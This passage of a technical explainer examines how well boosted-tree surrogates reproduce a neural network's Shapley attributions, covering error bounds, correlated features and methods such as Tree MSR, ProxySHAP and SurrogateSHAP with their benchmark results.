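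An RMS limit averages over many cases, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of any single explanation. The analyst can measure $e$ on one patient's own hybrids, but this takes new network queries, which could also be used to estimate the attributions directly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that in every case the square root of the sum of squared attribution errors is at most $2\sqrt{M}$ times the largest residual on any input. They take this to mean that accurate distillation (training one model to copy another) should leave attributions similar, though they call their limits conservative. The largest residual of a tree surrogate is hard to find, because a test set shows only the largest one among the inputs tested.

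### When two features always agree

All of these interventional limits depend on the residual on hybrids, and measuring fidelity on real data can't replace measuring this residual. For example, suppose the network computes $x_1 + x_2$, every row in the data has $x_1 = x_2$, and the trees learn $2x_1$. The explained case is (1, 1) and the background row is (0, 0).

| Input | In the data? | Network | Trees | Residual |
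|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trees match the network exactly on the data. In the network, each feature adds 1 regardless of order, so the attributions are (1, 1). In the trees, $x_1$ adds 2 and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (2, 0). Both pairs sum to 2. The error in the trees' attributions comes entirely from the two hybrids. The residual $r$ falls from 0 to −1 if $x_1$ comes first and from 1 to 0 if it comes second, so $\phi_1(r) = -1$. Adding $x_2$ raises the residual by 1 in either order, so $\phi_2(r) = 1$.

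Adding the two hybrids to the training data would help, because the network outputs 1 on both and the trees can reproduce that only by using both features. As with fever and cough, adding more rows like the existing ones would not help.

The problem remains when features nearly agree, which matters because real features seldom agree perfectly. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider the models $(1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same quantity with a little independent noise added to each. As the noise shrinks, the models for all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 become indistinguishable on the data. Their interventional attributions for the first two features remain $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$, which range from an even split to assigning the pair's whole contribution to $x_1$.

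They also prove that when features are dependent in certain ways, no multiple of the RMS residual on real data limits the interventional error. To read one of their examples as a residual, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a standard deviation of about 1, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the residual is $10(x_1 - x_2)$. The RMS residual on the data is only 0.14 because the two features almost cancel. They don't cancel in hybrids, so the RMS attribution error is about 10 for each feature. Boosted trees rarely predict far outside the range of their training targets, so a residual this large on hybrids would probably come from the network, whose outputs can be very large on inputs unlike its training data.

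A result by Lin and colleagues covers cases where only some hybrids are realistic. Suppose the trees match a network's probabilities to within 0.02 on realistic inputs, and 40% of the hybrids for some coalition are unrealistic. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the trees' value for that coalition can differ from the network's by up to 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.41. The unrealistic hybrids contribute 0.4 of that bound, and a test on real rows never includes them.

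### Conditional values and feature groups

Conditional Shapley values would be the same for the network and the trees in the example. Suppose half of the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the average output is 1. Once we know that either feature is 1, we know that the other is too, and both models output 2. The attributions are therefore (0.5, 0.5) for both models.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a limit on the combined error in the conditional attributions. If the errors are squared, summed over all features and averaged over the data, the square root of the result is at most the surrogate's RMS residual on real data. An R² of 0.95 on real rows would therefore limit the combined error to 0.22 standard deviations of the network's output, without any test on hybrid rows. Lin and colleagues tested the idea on two logistic regression models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3,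 1), using data in which the first two features were identical. The two models had nearly the same conditional attributions, but their interventional attributions could differ widely. The advantage of conditional attributions shrank as the correlation between the two features fell.

The drawback is having to estimate how the missing features depend on the present ones for a very large number of coalitions. Olsen and colleagues note that the most direct approach, averaging over rows that match the present features, is difficult because almost no row matches continuous features exactly. Looser matches give more rows but break the dependence that the method is supposed to preserve. Errors in these estimates replace the surrogate's errors on hybrids.

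Conditional values also agree here because they do not reflect the difference between the two models. If $x_1$ is a loan applicant's income and $x_2$ is a postcode score that closely follows income, a regulator may want to know whether the network uses the postcode. It does if it computes $x_1 + x_2$ but not if it computes $2x_1$, yet the conditional attributions are the same in both cases.

Researchers disagree about which kind of value to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. It also cites work on risk management by Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that interventional values rely on inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. Interventional values are the right choice for a surrogate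 meant to show what the network uses, provided that the analyst has tested the trees on hybrids.

Grouping correlated features avoids some of the conflict. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as one player, a hybrid takes both from the same row, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, and the group's attribution is 2 for both the network and the trees. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that when the groups are independent, their interventional and conditional values coincide, so fidelity on real rows is enough to limit the error. However, the explanation then doesn't divide the credit within a group. That may be acceptable for weight and body-mass index, but not for income and postcode if the regulator wants to know how much each contributed.

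### Steps and extrapolation

Trees also make errors when the features are independent, because they approximate smooth functions with steps. Suppose the network's output rises by 0.01 with each year of age, while the trees' output rises by 0.05 every five years, at 70, 75 and so on. Against a background patient aged 74, a patient aged 76 has an age attribution of 0.02 for the network and 0.05 for the trees. Against a background patient aged 71, a patient aged 74 has an age attribution of 0.03 for the network and 0 for the trees.

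When the background rows cover many ages, their errors nearly cancel in the average, leaving the residual at the patient's own age. This residual is at most 0.025 if each step is centred on the network's output, and with a step every year the limit would be 0.005. Steps therefore affect the attributions most when the background consists of a few rows that resemble the patient.

The trees' output stays constant beyond the training range, so the error can keep growing. If the oldest training patient was 80 and the network's output keeps rising with age, the age attribution for a 90-year-old is 0.10 too low. Comparing the two models' outputs for that patient would reveal the gap. Extrapolation is harder to notice in hybrids because each value may be within its usual range even when the combination is unusual, as with the three-year-old who weighs 80 kg.

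Eshbaugh measured how the fidelity of linear surrogates changes outside the training range, using California house prices. Both the network and the surrogate learned from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. A boosted surrogate would probably fit better within the training range, but its R² there would not show how well it fits outside.

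The form of the surrogate can also affect the explanation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* grouped surrogates of one simulation by the similarity of their SHAP values, and two neural networks landed in the same group as spline and polynomial models, which are also smooth. Because a tree ensemble's predictions change in steps, comparing its attributions with those from a smooth surrogate is a useful check.

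### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation misdescribes the model for some inputs. Rudin adds that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect and we cannot tell which, we cannot trust any of them, or the model.

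The first step assumes that the surrogate is simple enough to read. A thousand trees that matched the network exactly would be as hard to read as the network but still useful, because TreeSHAP could compute exact attributions from them. But real surrogates have errors, so the objection depends on whether the analyst can find out how large they are and where they occur. An analyst who can query the network can measure the residual on hybrids, apply the limits above, and estimate the missing term for a particular case by sampling. An auditor who has only a log of past predictions can do none of this for hybrids, so Rudin's objection holds in that case.

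Some philosophers reply that the natural sciences routinely use descriptions that are not strictly true, such as idealizations, which are intentional distortions in a theory or model (Sullivan, 2024, *SIDEs*). Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts approximate explanations if users know where the explanations are inaccurate, state the conditions under which they hold and test their predictions. A physicist who ignores friction does so deliberately and usually knows when it matters, but an analyst doesn't choose where a surrogate's errors fall and must measure them before using this defence. Oh acknowledges leaving open what counts as a sufficient limit. For interventional attributions, one candidate is $2e$, which an analyst can compare with the gaps between the features' attributions.

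Rudin also objects that a model can copy another's predictions while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. This is the $x_1 = x_2$ problem again, and high fidelity on real defendants could not have shown whether COMPAS used race. Changing only a defendant's race and running COMPAS again would have been a better test, if the system accepted race as an input and outsiders could query it.

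Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a name that is accurate when nobody has tested the surrogate on hybrids.

Rudin prefers to replace the network with an interpretable model, since on structured data with meaningful features the difference in accuracy is often small. A boosted ensemble is too complex to count as interpretable. But if the trees predict real outcomes as well as the network does, an organisation could use the trees instead. TreeSHAP would then explain the model that makes the decisions, with no surrogate error.

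### High fidelity without the network's advantage

Fidelity to the network does not show how accurately the trees predict the true outcomes. Eshbaugh compared three models of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear model trained on the true costs, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions.

| Model | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
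| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate predicted costs worse than the simple model that never used the network, even though the surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92, which many analysts would accept. The network's advantage over the simple model was only 0.09 in R². The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, which was large enough to contain most of that advantage, so an explanation based on the surrogate could leave out the reason for using a network.

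In the house-price experiment, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same for middle and high incomes. However, its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the highest tenth of incomes. The network was less accurate on high incomes, and the surrogate's errors in copying it happened to bring predictions closer to actual prices. Predicting prices more accurately than the network is therefore not evidence that the surrogate explains it faithfully.

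Eshbaugh's surrogates were linear, and boosted trees can capture much of the curvature and interaction that a linear model misses. Trees could still have the problem if the network's advantage came from small effects or rare combinations of features. If true outcomes are available, an analyst can compare the accuracy of the network, the trees and a simple baseline on the same test cases. If the trees are clearly less accurate than the network, they have probably missed something it learned.

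### What a surrogate can support

Attributions from a well-tested surrogate support claims about the network's input-output behaviour, such as "replacing this patient's temperature with values from the background patients lowers the network's output by 0.27 on average, over all orders of adding features". This average may not match the effect of a particular change in temperature. For example, if the output rises between 37 °C and 38 °C and is flat above that, a patient at 38.9 °C can have a large attribution for temperature even though cooling the patient to 38.4 °C would not change the output.

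Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring some kinds of model behaviour. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) is more optimistic, and cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. An analyst can find out what a small change would do by making that change and running the network.

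Even if the trees reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, the attributions would not show how the network computes them. Lin and colleagues note that methods like the Shapley value give the same attributions to any two models whose outputs match on every input. A network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ in a single layer would therefore get the same attributions as one that reaches the same sum through dozens of layers. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations of this kind need not replicate a system's reasoning, and defend them as a source of functional understanding, meaning knowledge of how outputs depend on inputs.

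A faithful surrogate also copies the network's mistakes, as Burger points out, so claims about the data need further evidence. Conditional values suit such claims better than interventional values do. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the outcome equals the model's output plus independent noise, the conditional attributions of the model and of the outcome are identical. Interventional values have no such guarantee when features are correlated, because the network may use either of two features that predict the outcome equally well. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a study of gene expression in blood cancer in which conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables.

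Claims about causes need the most evidence. A drug that lowers fever would lower the pneumonia network's output, but it would not necessarily cure pneumonia. Attributions can still suggest what to investigate. Oh describes a study of type 2 diabetes in which Klein and colleagues used attribution methods on a network that classified images of pancreatic tissue. The results led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets that produce insulin. In a separate statistical analysis that controlled for age, sex and body-mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were closer to fat cells. The evidence for that association came from the measurements. Showing that the fat cells impair the islets would take an experiment.

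## Fitting trees to masked versions of one input

An analyst who can query the network can estimate the residual's Shapley value for a particular prediction instead of only limiting its size. The analyst trains a coalition surrogate for that input, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and uses the same queries to estimate the error in them. Witter and colleagues call this approach Regression MSR, or Tree MSR when the fitted model is a tree ensemble.

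### The procedure

1. Fix the input $x$ and the background rows, which together define the value function $v$.
2. Draw $m$ coalitions at random.
3. Run the network on the hybrid inputs for each coalition and record $v(S)$.
4. Fit boosted trees $g$ to the results. Each training row has $M$ columns, with a 1 for a present feature and a 0 for a missing one, and its target is $v(S)$.
5. Run TreeSHAP on the row of ones against the row of zeros to get $\phi_i(g)$.
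6. Estimate the Shapley values of $v - g$ from the sampled coalitions and add them.

Steps 5 and 6 together give

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[v(S_j) - g(S_j)\bigr]\,\frac{a_i(S_j)}{q(S_j)}$$

where $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$ and

$$a_i(S) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|)!}{M!} & \text{if } i \in S \\[2ex] -\dfrac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

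The numbers $a_i(S)$ come from expanding the Shapley formula so that each coalition appears once, with a plus sign if it contains feature $i$ and a minus sign otherwise. Dividing by $q(S)$ compensates for drawing some coalitions more often than others.

MSR stands for maximum sample reuse. Every coalition either contains a given feature or lacks it, so each value $v(S)$ contributes to the estimates for all $M$ features. A simpler sampler that measures one feature's effect at a time needs two values, $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S)$, which contribute only to the estimate for feature $i$.

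Without a surrogate, MSR is noisy because its variance depends on the squares of the values $v(S)$, which can be large even when adding a feature barely changes the output. Subtracting the surrogate $g$ first replaces those values with residuals. If the network's outputs are typically around 0.5 and the residuals around 0.02, the standard error falls by a factor of roughly 25 for the same number of queries.

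Fitting the trees to masked versions of the input corrects the attributions for the network that computes $x_1 + x_2$. With (1, 1) as the explained case and (0, 0) as the background row, trees that computed $2x_1$ gave attributions of (2, 0) instead of (1, 1).

| Features present | $v(S)$ | $g(S)$ | Residual | $a_1(S)$ | $a_2(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | −1 | ½ | −½ |
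| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ | ½ |
| both | 2 | 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Multiplying each residual by $a_1(S)$ and adding the results gives −1 for $x_1$, and the same calculation with $a_2(S)$ gives +1 for $x_2$. The corrected attributions are (2, 0) + (−1, +1) = (1, 1).

With more features, the analyst has to estimate this sum from a sample of coalitions. Suppose the analyst draws one of the four coalitions, each with probability ¼. The correction is (0, 0) half the time and (−2, +2) the other half. The average is (−1, +1), so the estimate is unbiased, but any single draw is wrong. The analyst has to sample enough coalitions to average out this noise, and fewer are enough when the residuals are small.

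### Cross-fitting

Trees trained only on the empty coalition and the coalition with both features could easily learn $2x_1$, which fits both perfectly. If the analyst also computed the correction from those two coalitions, the residuals would be zero and the attributions would stay at (2, 0). Boosted trees usually leave some error on their training coalitions, but less than on other coalitions. A correction computed from the training coalitions is therefore too small, and the estimate stays too close to the trees' own attributions.

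Computing the correction from coalitions outside the training set removes this bias. Because $g$ is fixed once training ends, the correction from fresh coalitions averages exactly $\phi_i(v - g)$ over repeated samples. Adding $\phi_i(g)$ therefore gives an estimate that averages $\phi_i(v)$. This holds even if the trees fit badly, although a bad fit makes the estimate noisier.

Setting coalitions aside for the correction leaves fewer for training. Cross-fitting avoids most of that loss:

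1. Divide the sampled coalitions into $k$ parts.
2. For each part, train trees on all the other parts and compute their Shapley values.
3. Correct those values using the part left out of training.
4. Average the $k$ corrected estimates.

Witter and colleagues use $k = 10$, so they fit each set of trees to 90% of the coalitions and use every coalition once for correction.

For inputs with fewer than 50 features, their code never draws the same coalition twice, so the formula has to change. The coalitions left out of training have larger residuals than the training coalitions, so they do not represent the full set. The code therefore counts the residuals on the training coalitions exactly and uses the left-out coalitions to represent only those outside the training set. In the $x_1 + x_2$ example, suppose one part contains the coalitions with no features and both features, and the other contains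 the two single-feature coalitions. Trees trained on the first part learn $2x_1$, and the correction changes their attributions from (2, 0) to the correct values, (1, 1). Trees trained on the second part always output 1, which gives attributions of (0, 0), and the correction changes these to (1, 1) as well.

Witter and colleagues compared cross-fitting with a version that trains and corrects on the same coalitions. They tested each dataset with several ways of weighting coalitions, including the Shapley weights. Cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations, and the version without it typically had 1.8 times as much error. Cross-fitting took between 2.6 and 9.9 times as long because it trains ten sets of trees. It needs no extra network queries, so it is usually worth using when the network is slow.

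*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* instead recommends using the same coalitions for training and correction. This advice is based on a comparison with a single split, in which some coalitions were used only for training and the others only for correction. Cross-fitting uses every coalition for both, so the two results are compatible.

### Which coalitions to draw

Training minimises the trees' squared error on the sampled coalitions, so the sampling probabilities determine where the trees fit best. Witter and colleagues choose probabilities that make the expected training error proportional to their bound on the squared attribution error. For Shapley values, this makes the probability of drawing a coalition of size $s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(M-s)}$ for sizes from 1 to $M-1$. With 30 features, about 14% of the draws contain either 1 or 29 features, and 2.5%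 contain 15. This sampling favours very small and very large coalitions less than KernelSHAP does, but more than Leverage SHAP does.

For a fixed number of parts, the bound is proportional to the trees' weighted squared error divided by the number of queries. More queries therefore reduce the attribution error both by averaging out more noise and by giving the trees more training data. A linear surrogate gains less from extra data. When Witter and colleagues fitted surrogates to networks and random forests, the linear model's error levelled off as the number of queries grew, while the boosted trees' error kept falling.

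Leverage SHAP is a special case of Regression MSR. If $g$ is the additive model from Leverage SHAP's regression, and the analyst uses the same coalitions for the fit and the correction, the correction is always zero. Tree MSR replaces the additive model with trees, which can represent interactions but don't guarantee a zero correction, so it needs the correction step.

### How accurate Tree MSR is

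Witter and colleagues measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true attributions, divided by the squared norm of the true ones. Each explanation used a single background row, so evaluating a coalition took one query, and the limit was 40 queries per feature. Averaged over eight datasets, the error was 1.35 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for Tree MSR, 4.57 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for Leverage SHAP, 8.76 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for KernelSHAP and 1.48 × 10<sup>−3</sup> for permutation sampling.

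Only four of these datasets involved a neural network. Computing a network's true Shapley values requires evaluating every coalition, so for the datasets with 30 or more features the researchers explained random forests, whose true values they could compute from the trees. A forest favours a surrogate made of trees, because the surrogate can copy its steps. The table therefore separates the two groups, with errors in millionths:

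| Dataset (features) | Tree MSR | Leverage SHAP | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural networks* | | | | |
| Adult (12) | 17 | 543 | 1,570 | 4,260 |
| Forest Fires (13) | 29 | 79 | 70 | 233 |
| Real Estate (15) | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Bike Sharing (16) | 620 | 1,910 | 2,810 | 5,870 |
| **Average** | **167** | **633** | **1,112** | **2,591** |
| *Random forests* | | | | |
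| Breast Cancer (30) | 314 | 973 | 2,300 | 1,070 |
| Independent (60) | 71 | 79 | 150 | 274 |
| NHANES (79) | 0.033 | 9.3 | 13 | 27 |
| Communities (101) | 26 | 65 | 92 | 103 |
| **Average** | **103** | **281** | **639** | **368** |

Tree MSR's average error was 3.8 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the networks and 2.7 times lower on the forests, so including the forests did not inflate its overall lead at this budget. The network average depends mostly on Bike Sharing, but Tree MSR also had the lowest error on Adult and Forest Fires. On each of these three datasets, at least three-quarters of Tree MSR's errors were below Leverage SHAP's median. On Real Estate, all four methods were so accurate that the differences have no practical importance.

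These averages are somewhat noisy. On the four networks, a second version of Leverage SHAP, which drew different coalitions, had an average error of 483 millionths instead of 633. Compared with that version, Tree MSR's error would be lower by a factor of 2.9 rather than 3.8, which is still a substantial lead.

For someone reading an explanation, the gain in accuracy is smaller than these ratios, because they compare squared errors. After taking square roots, we get a typical error on the networks of 1.3% of the size of the attributions for Tree MSR and 2.5% for Leverage SHAP. Both methods are accurate enough to identify the leading features. The stronger reason to use Tree MSR is that it needs fewer queries. Leverage SHAP's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so it would need between three and four times as many to match Tree MSR on the networks.

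The networks had at most 16 features, and the budget of 480 queries for Adult covered almost an eighth of its 4,096 coalitions. These results are therefore weak evidence about networks with 50 or 100 features.

Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP when there are few queries per feature. KernelSHAP's additive model has only one coefficient per feature to estimate, while boosted trees also have to learn which features interact, which takes more data. Witter and colleagues warn that accuracy can also drop on datasets with less structure for the trees to learn. The results in the table are unlikely to hold with only five queries per feature.

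### Related methods

Several other methods fit boosted trees to coalition values. They differ in what they compute from the trees and in whether they correct for the residual:

| Method | Main use | What it computes from the trees | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | Attributions for single features | Exact Shapley values | Yes, with cross-fitting |
| ProxySPEX | Interactions in language-model inputs | The largest Fourier terms | Optional refit of those terms |
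| ProxySHAP | Interactions in many kinds of model | Exact interaction values | Only where it helps |
| SurrogateSHAP | Credit for contributors of training data | Exact Shapley values | No |

### ProxySPEX: long text inputs

*ProxySPEX* handles inputs of several hundred words. It repeatedly replaces about half of the words, chosen at random, with a mask token and records the language model's output. It then fits boosted trees to a few thousand of these results. A "missing" word is therefore a masked word, so the method needs no background rows.

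It then rewrites the trees as a sum of Fourier terms. For a set of features $T$, the Fourier term is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^M}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

which compares the outputs when an even number of the features in $T$ are present with the outputs when an odd number are. The Shapley values follow from these terms:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

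In the first fever-and-cough tree, $v$ is 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with one and 80 with both. The term for fever is (20 − 40 + 40 − 80)/4 = −15, so fever's Shapley value is 30, as before. The term for the pair is (20 − 40 − 40 + 80)/4 = 5, which is nonzero because the two symptoms interact. It does not affect the Shapley values, because the pair has an even number of features.

The method keeps only the largest terms. About 200 were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on a film-review task and an image-captioning task. The method can then refit these terms to the recorded outputs by regression. Refitting cannot restore the dropped terms, so Witter and colleagues classify the method as neither unbiased nor consistent.

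Boosted trees suit this problem because interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. If three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of those words usually have strong effects too. The researchers listed the strongest terms for 20 inputs from each of the two tasks. When they removed one word from each term, the shorter term was also on the list more than 80% of the time. Trees find such patterns easily because they add one feature at a time to a path. Boosted trees did poorly in simulations where a few interactions were strong but their subsets were not.

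On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model. It also matched SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, with about a tenth of the queries. At the highest setting, a 256-word review still took 16,384 queries, or 64 per word.

These tests do not measure the accuracy of the Shapley values. They drew every coalition with equal probability, so for a text of 300 words nearly all masks left between 124 and 176 words visible. A surrogate that predicts well on masks of these sizes can still give wrong attributions, because very small and very large coalitions have large weights in a Shapley value. An analyst who wants Shapley values should draw masks of all sizes and add the residual correction.

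### ProxySHAP: interactions and when to correct them

ProxySHAP, which *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced in May 2026, computes interaction values from the trees exactly. For two features $i$ and $j$, the Shapley interaction averages

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

over coalitions $S$ that contain neither. In the fever-and-cough tree it is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, the extra output from having both symptoms together. For the network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ it is zero.

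The calculation goes through the leaves, as interventional TreeSHAP does. A leaf contributes to an interaction only if its path tests all of the features involved. The time for one interaction grows with the number of nodes in the trees. The alternative is to convert Fourier terms, and a tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ of them, or 4,096 at depth 6 and about a million at depth 10. In the paper's tests, going through the leaves was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier method, except that the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster for third-order interactions (those among three features) in trees of depth 3.

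The benchmark covers 54 datasets. ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP to interactions. But KernelSHAP-IQ did better than ProxySHAP on some datasets of about 30 features when it could make many queries.

Thirty of the 54 datasets involve neural networks, including image classifiers, a text classifier, graph networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The other 24 involve boosted trees, which a tree surrogate can copy more easily. None of the 30 networks has more than 35 features, so all the results for 1,000 features or more come from tree surrogates fitted to boosted trees. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and note that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on the non-tree models.

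The residual correction reliably improved the attributions of single features, but it could make interactions less accurate. With $M$ features and $m$ queries, the paper's upper bound on the correction's variance scales, ignoring constants, as $(\log M)/m$ for single features, $M/m$ for pairs and $M^2/m$ for triples. With 60 features, these factors are about $4/m$, $60/m$ and $3{,}600/m$. For triples, the noise in the correction can easily exceed the error it is meant to remove.

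The experiments followed this pattern. The correction still helped for pairs on datasets with up to 90 features if the budget was large, but for triples it made the results worse in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. The paper therefore advises using the correction for interactions mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than $M^{k-1}$ for interactions among $k$ features. For ordinary attributions, where $k = 1$, the analyst should normally include it.

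The paper also tested tree settings. Shallow trees worked best with few coalitions, and deeper trees became more useful as the budget grew. Extensive tuning often selected many shallow trees:

| Setting | XGBoost default | Informed by tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | 2,000 |
| Maximum depth | 6 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| L2 regularisation | 1 | 5 |

The tuned settings were better than the defaults for small budgets and for more than 1,000 features. With moderate numbers of features, the defaults caught up as the budget increased. The analyst can compare both by cross-validation on the coalitions already evaluated, which takes computing time but no new queries.

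### SurrogateSHAP: no correction

*SurrogateSHAP* defines the value of a coalition of data contributors as the quality of the images a generator would produce if trained only on their data. The method avoids retraining by using the full generator with prompts that belong to the coalition's members. For a dataset of 20 image classes, this reduced the time per coalition from 234 minutes to 11.

It then fits boosted trees and reports their Shapley values without correction. In artificial games with ten players and interactions among up to three of them, its error after 512 queries was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP worked well when the games were purely additive, as expected from an additive regression.

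The experiments with image generators used fewer queries per player. For 258 artists, the researchers evaluated 700 coalitions, or fewer than three per artist. They scored each method by adding up its attributions for the contributors in each new coalition, ranking the coalitions by these totals, and comparing that ranking with the one by actual value. On the 20 image classes, the trees' rank correlation was 0.80 for one quality measure and 0.51 for another, compared with 0.48 and 0.35 for leaving out one contributor at a time. The trees also did better than KernelSHAP on the same coalitions. These scores do not measure error in the Shapley values, which nobody could compute for these generators.

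Tree MSR's correction adds noise when few coalitions are available, which may explain why Tree MSR did poorly at small budgets while SurrogateSHAP, which omits the correction, succeeded with few queries. ProxySPEX also omits it and was more accurate than KernelSHAP at budgets up to five queries per feature. Leaving out the correction may therefore make sense at very small budgets, but then the errors are not guaranteed to average out.

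In a medical example, a generator of skin images had learned a spurious link between patients' sex and melanoma. The correlation between the two in its output was 0.21. SurrogateSHAP attributed most of the link to one of the ten hospitals that supplied images. When the researchers removed that hospital's data and retrained the generator, the correlation fell to 0.0005. This confirms that the hospital contributed to the link, but not that the attributions to the other nine were accurate.

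### One surrogate for all inputs and masks

A coalition surrogate applies to one input, but an analyst can also train a single model on many inputs and masks. Olsen and colleagues include this approach in their comparison of methods for conditional Shapley values.

Each training row contains an input with some features hidden and the mask that shows which ones. The target is the network's output on the complete input. For the 71-year-old pneumonia patient with temperature hidden, the row would contain the age, the cough and the mask (1, 0, 1), and the target would be 0.81. Many other patients of about 71 with a cough have different temperatures and therefore different targets. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of these targets, which is the conditional value of the coalition containing age and cough.

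This training needs only one network query per complete input, and the analyst can reuse the output with any number of masks. The fitted model supplies coalition values for new inputs without further queries. But it does not provide interventional values, because the network never runs on hybrid inputs. Checking the estimates is also harder than with Tree MSR, because a single network query does not give the true conditional value of a coalition.

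### What each explanation costs

Tree MSR requires new network queries for every explained input. With 30 features and 40 queries per feature, one explanation uses 1,200 coalitions. If the value function averages over 100 background rows, each explanation needs 120,000 network evaluations, more than twice the 50,000 needed to label the training set for an input surrogate. Ten thousand explanations would need 1.2 billion. With a single background row, Tree MSR's total exceeds the input surrogate's 50,000 evaluations at the 42nd explanation. Cross-fitting also requires training ten tree ensembles per explanation.

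As with permutation sampling, the analyst can save queries by drawing one background row at random for each coalition. This makes the recorded values noisy but leaves the cross-fitted estimate unbiased. In a separate experiment, Witter and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the value function and found Tree MSR particularly resistant to it. Noise from changing the background row, however, could be larger for some coalitions than for others.

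An existing input surrogate can also replace the coalition trees. The analyst computes the surrogate's interventional Shapley values for the case, runs both models on a sample of hybrid inputs, and uses the differences to estimate the residual's Shapley values. If none of those hybrids were in the surrogate's training data, this needs no cross-fitting, and all the new queries can be used to estimate the correction. Whether this works better than Tree MSR depends on how well the surrogate fits that case's hybrids. A hospital could use one set of trees for routine explanations and correct an explanation this way when a patient contests a result.

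## How to compare the attributions with direct estimates

An analyst can check an input surrogate by explaining a sample of cases twice, with TreeSHAP on the trees and with a direct estimator such as KernelSHAP on the network. The two sets of attributions will rarely match exactly. The surrogate may be inaccurate, but the direct estimate also contains sampling noise, and the two calculations may use different background rows or output scales. A few more runs can separate these causes, and some of them don't require querying the network.

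### Matching the two calculations

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a procedure for investigating why two methods disagree. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The methods disagree in substance only if a difference remains after these steps.

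The trees' values should be interventional, because KernelSHAP and permutation sampling use hybrid inputs. The wrong variant is easy to compute by accident. According to Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, the open-source explanation library Alibi computes interventional values if `fit` is given reference rows, and path-dependent values otherwise.

Both calculations also need the same background rows with the same weights. Alibi can shrink a large background set automatically, by subsampling if the analyst has specified categorical variables and by clustering otherwise. It is safer to leave this option off and give both methods the same saved rows.

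The output scale has to match too. If the trees predict logits, the direct estimator must explain the network's logits.

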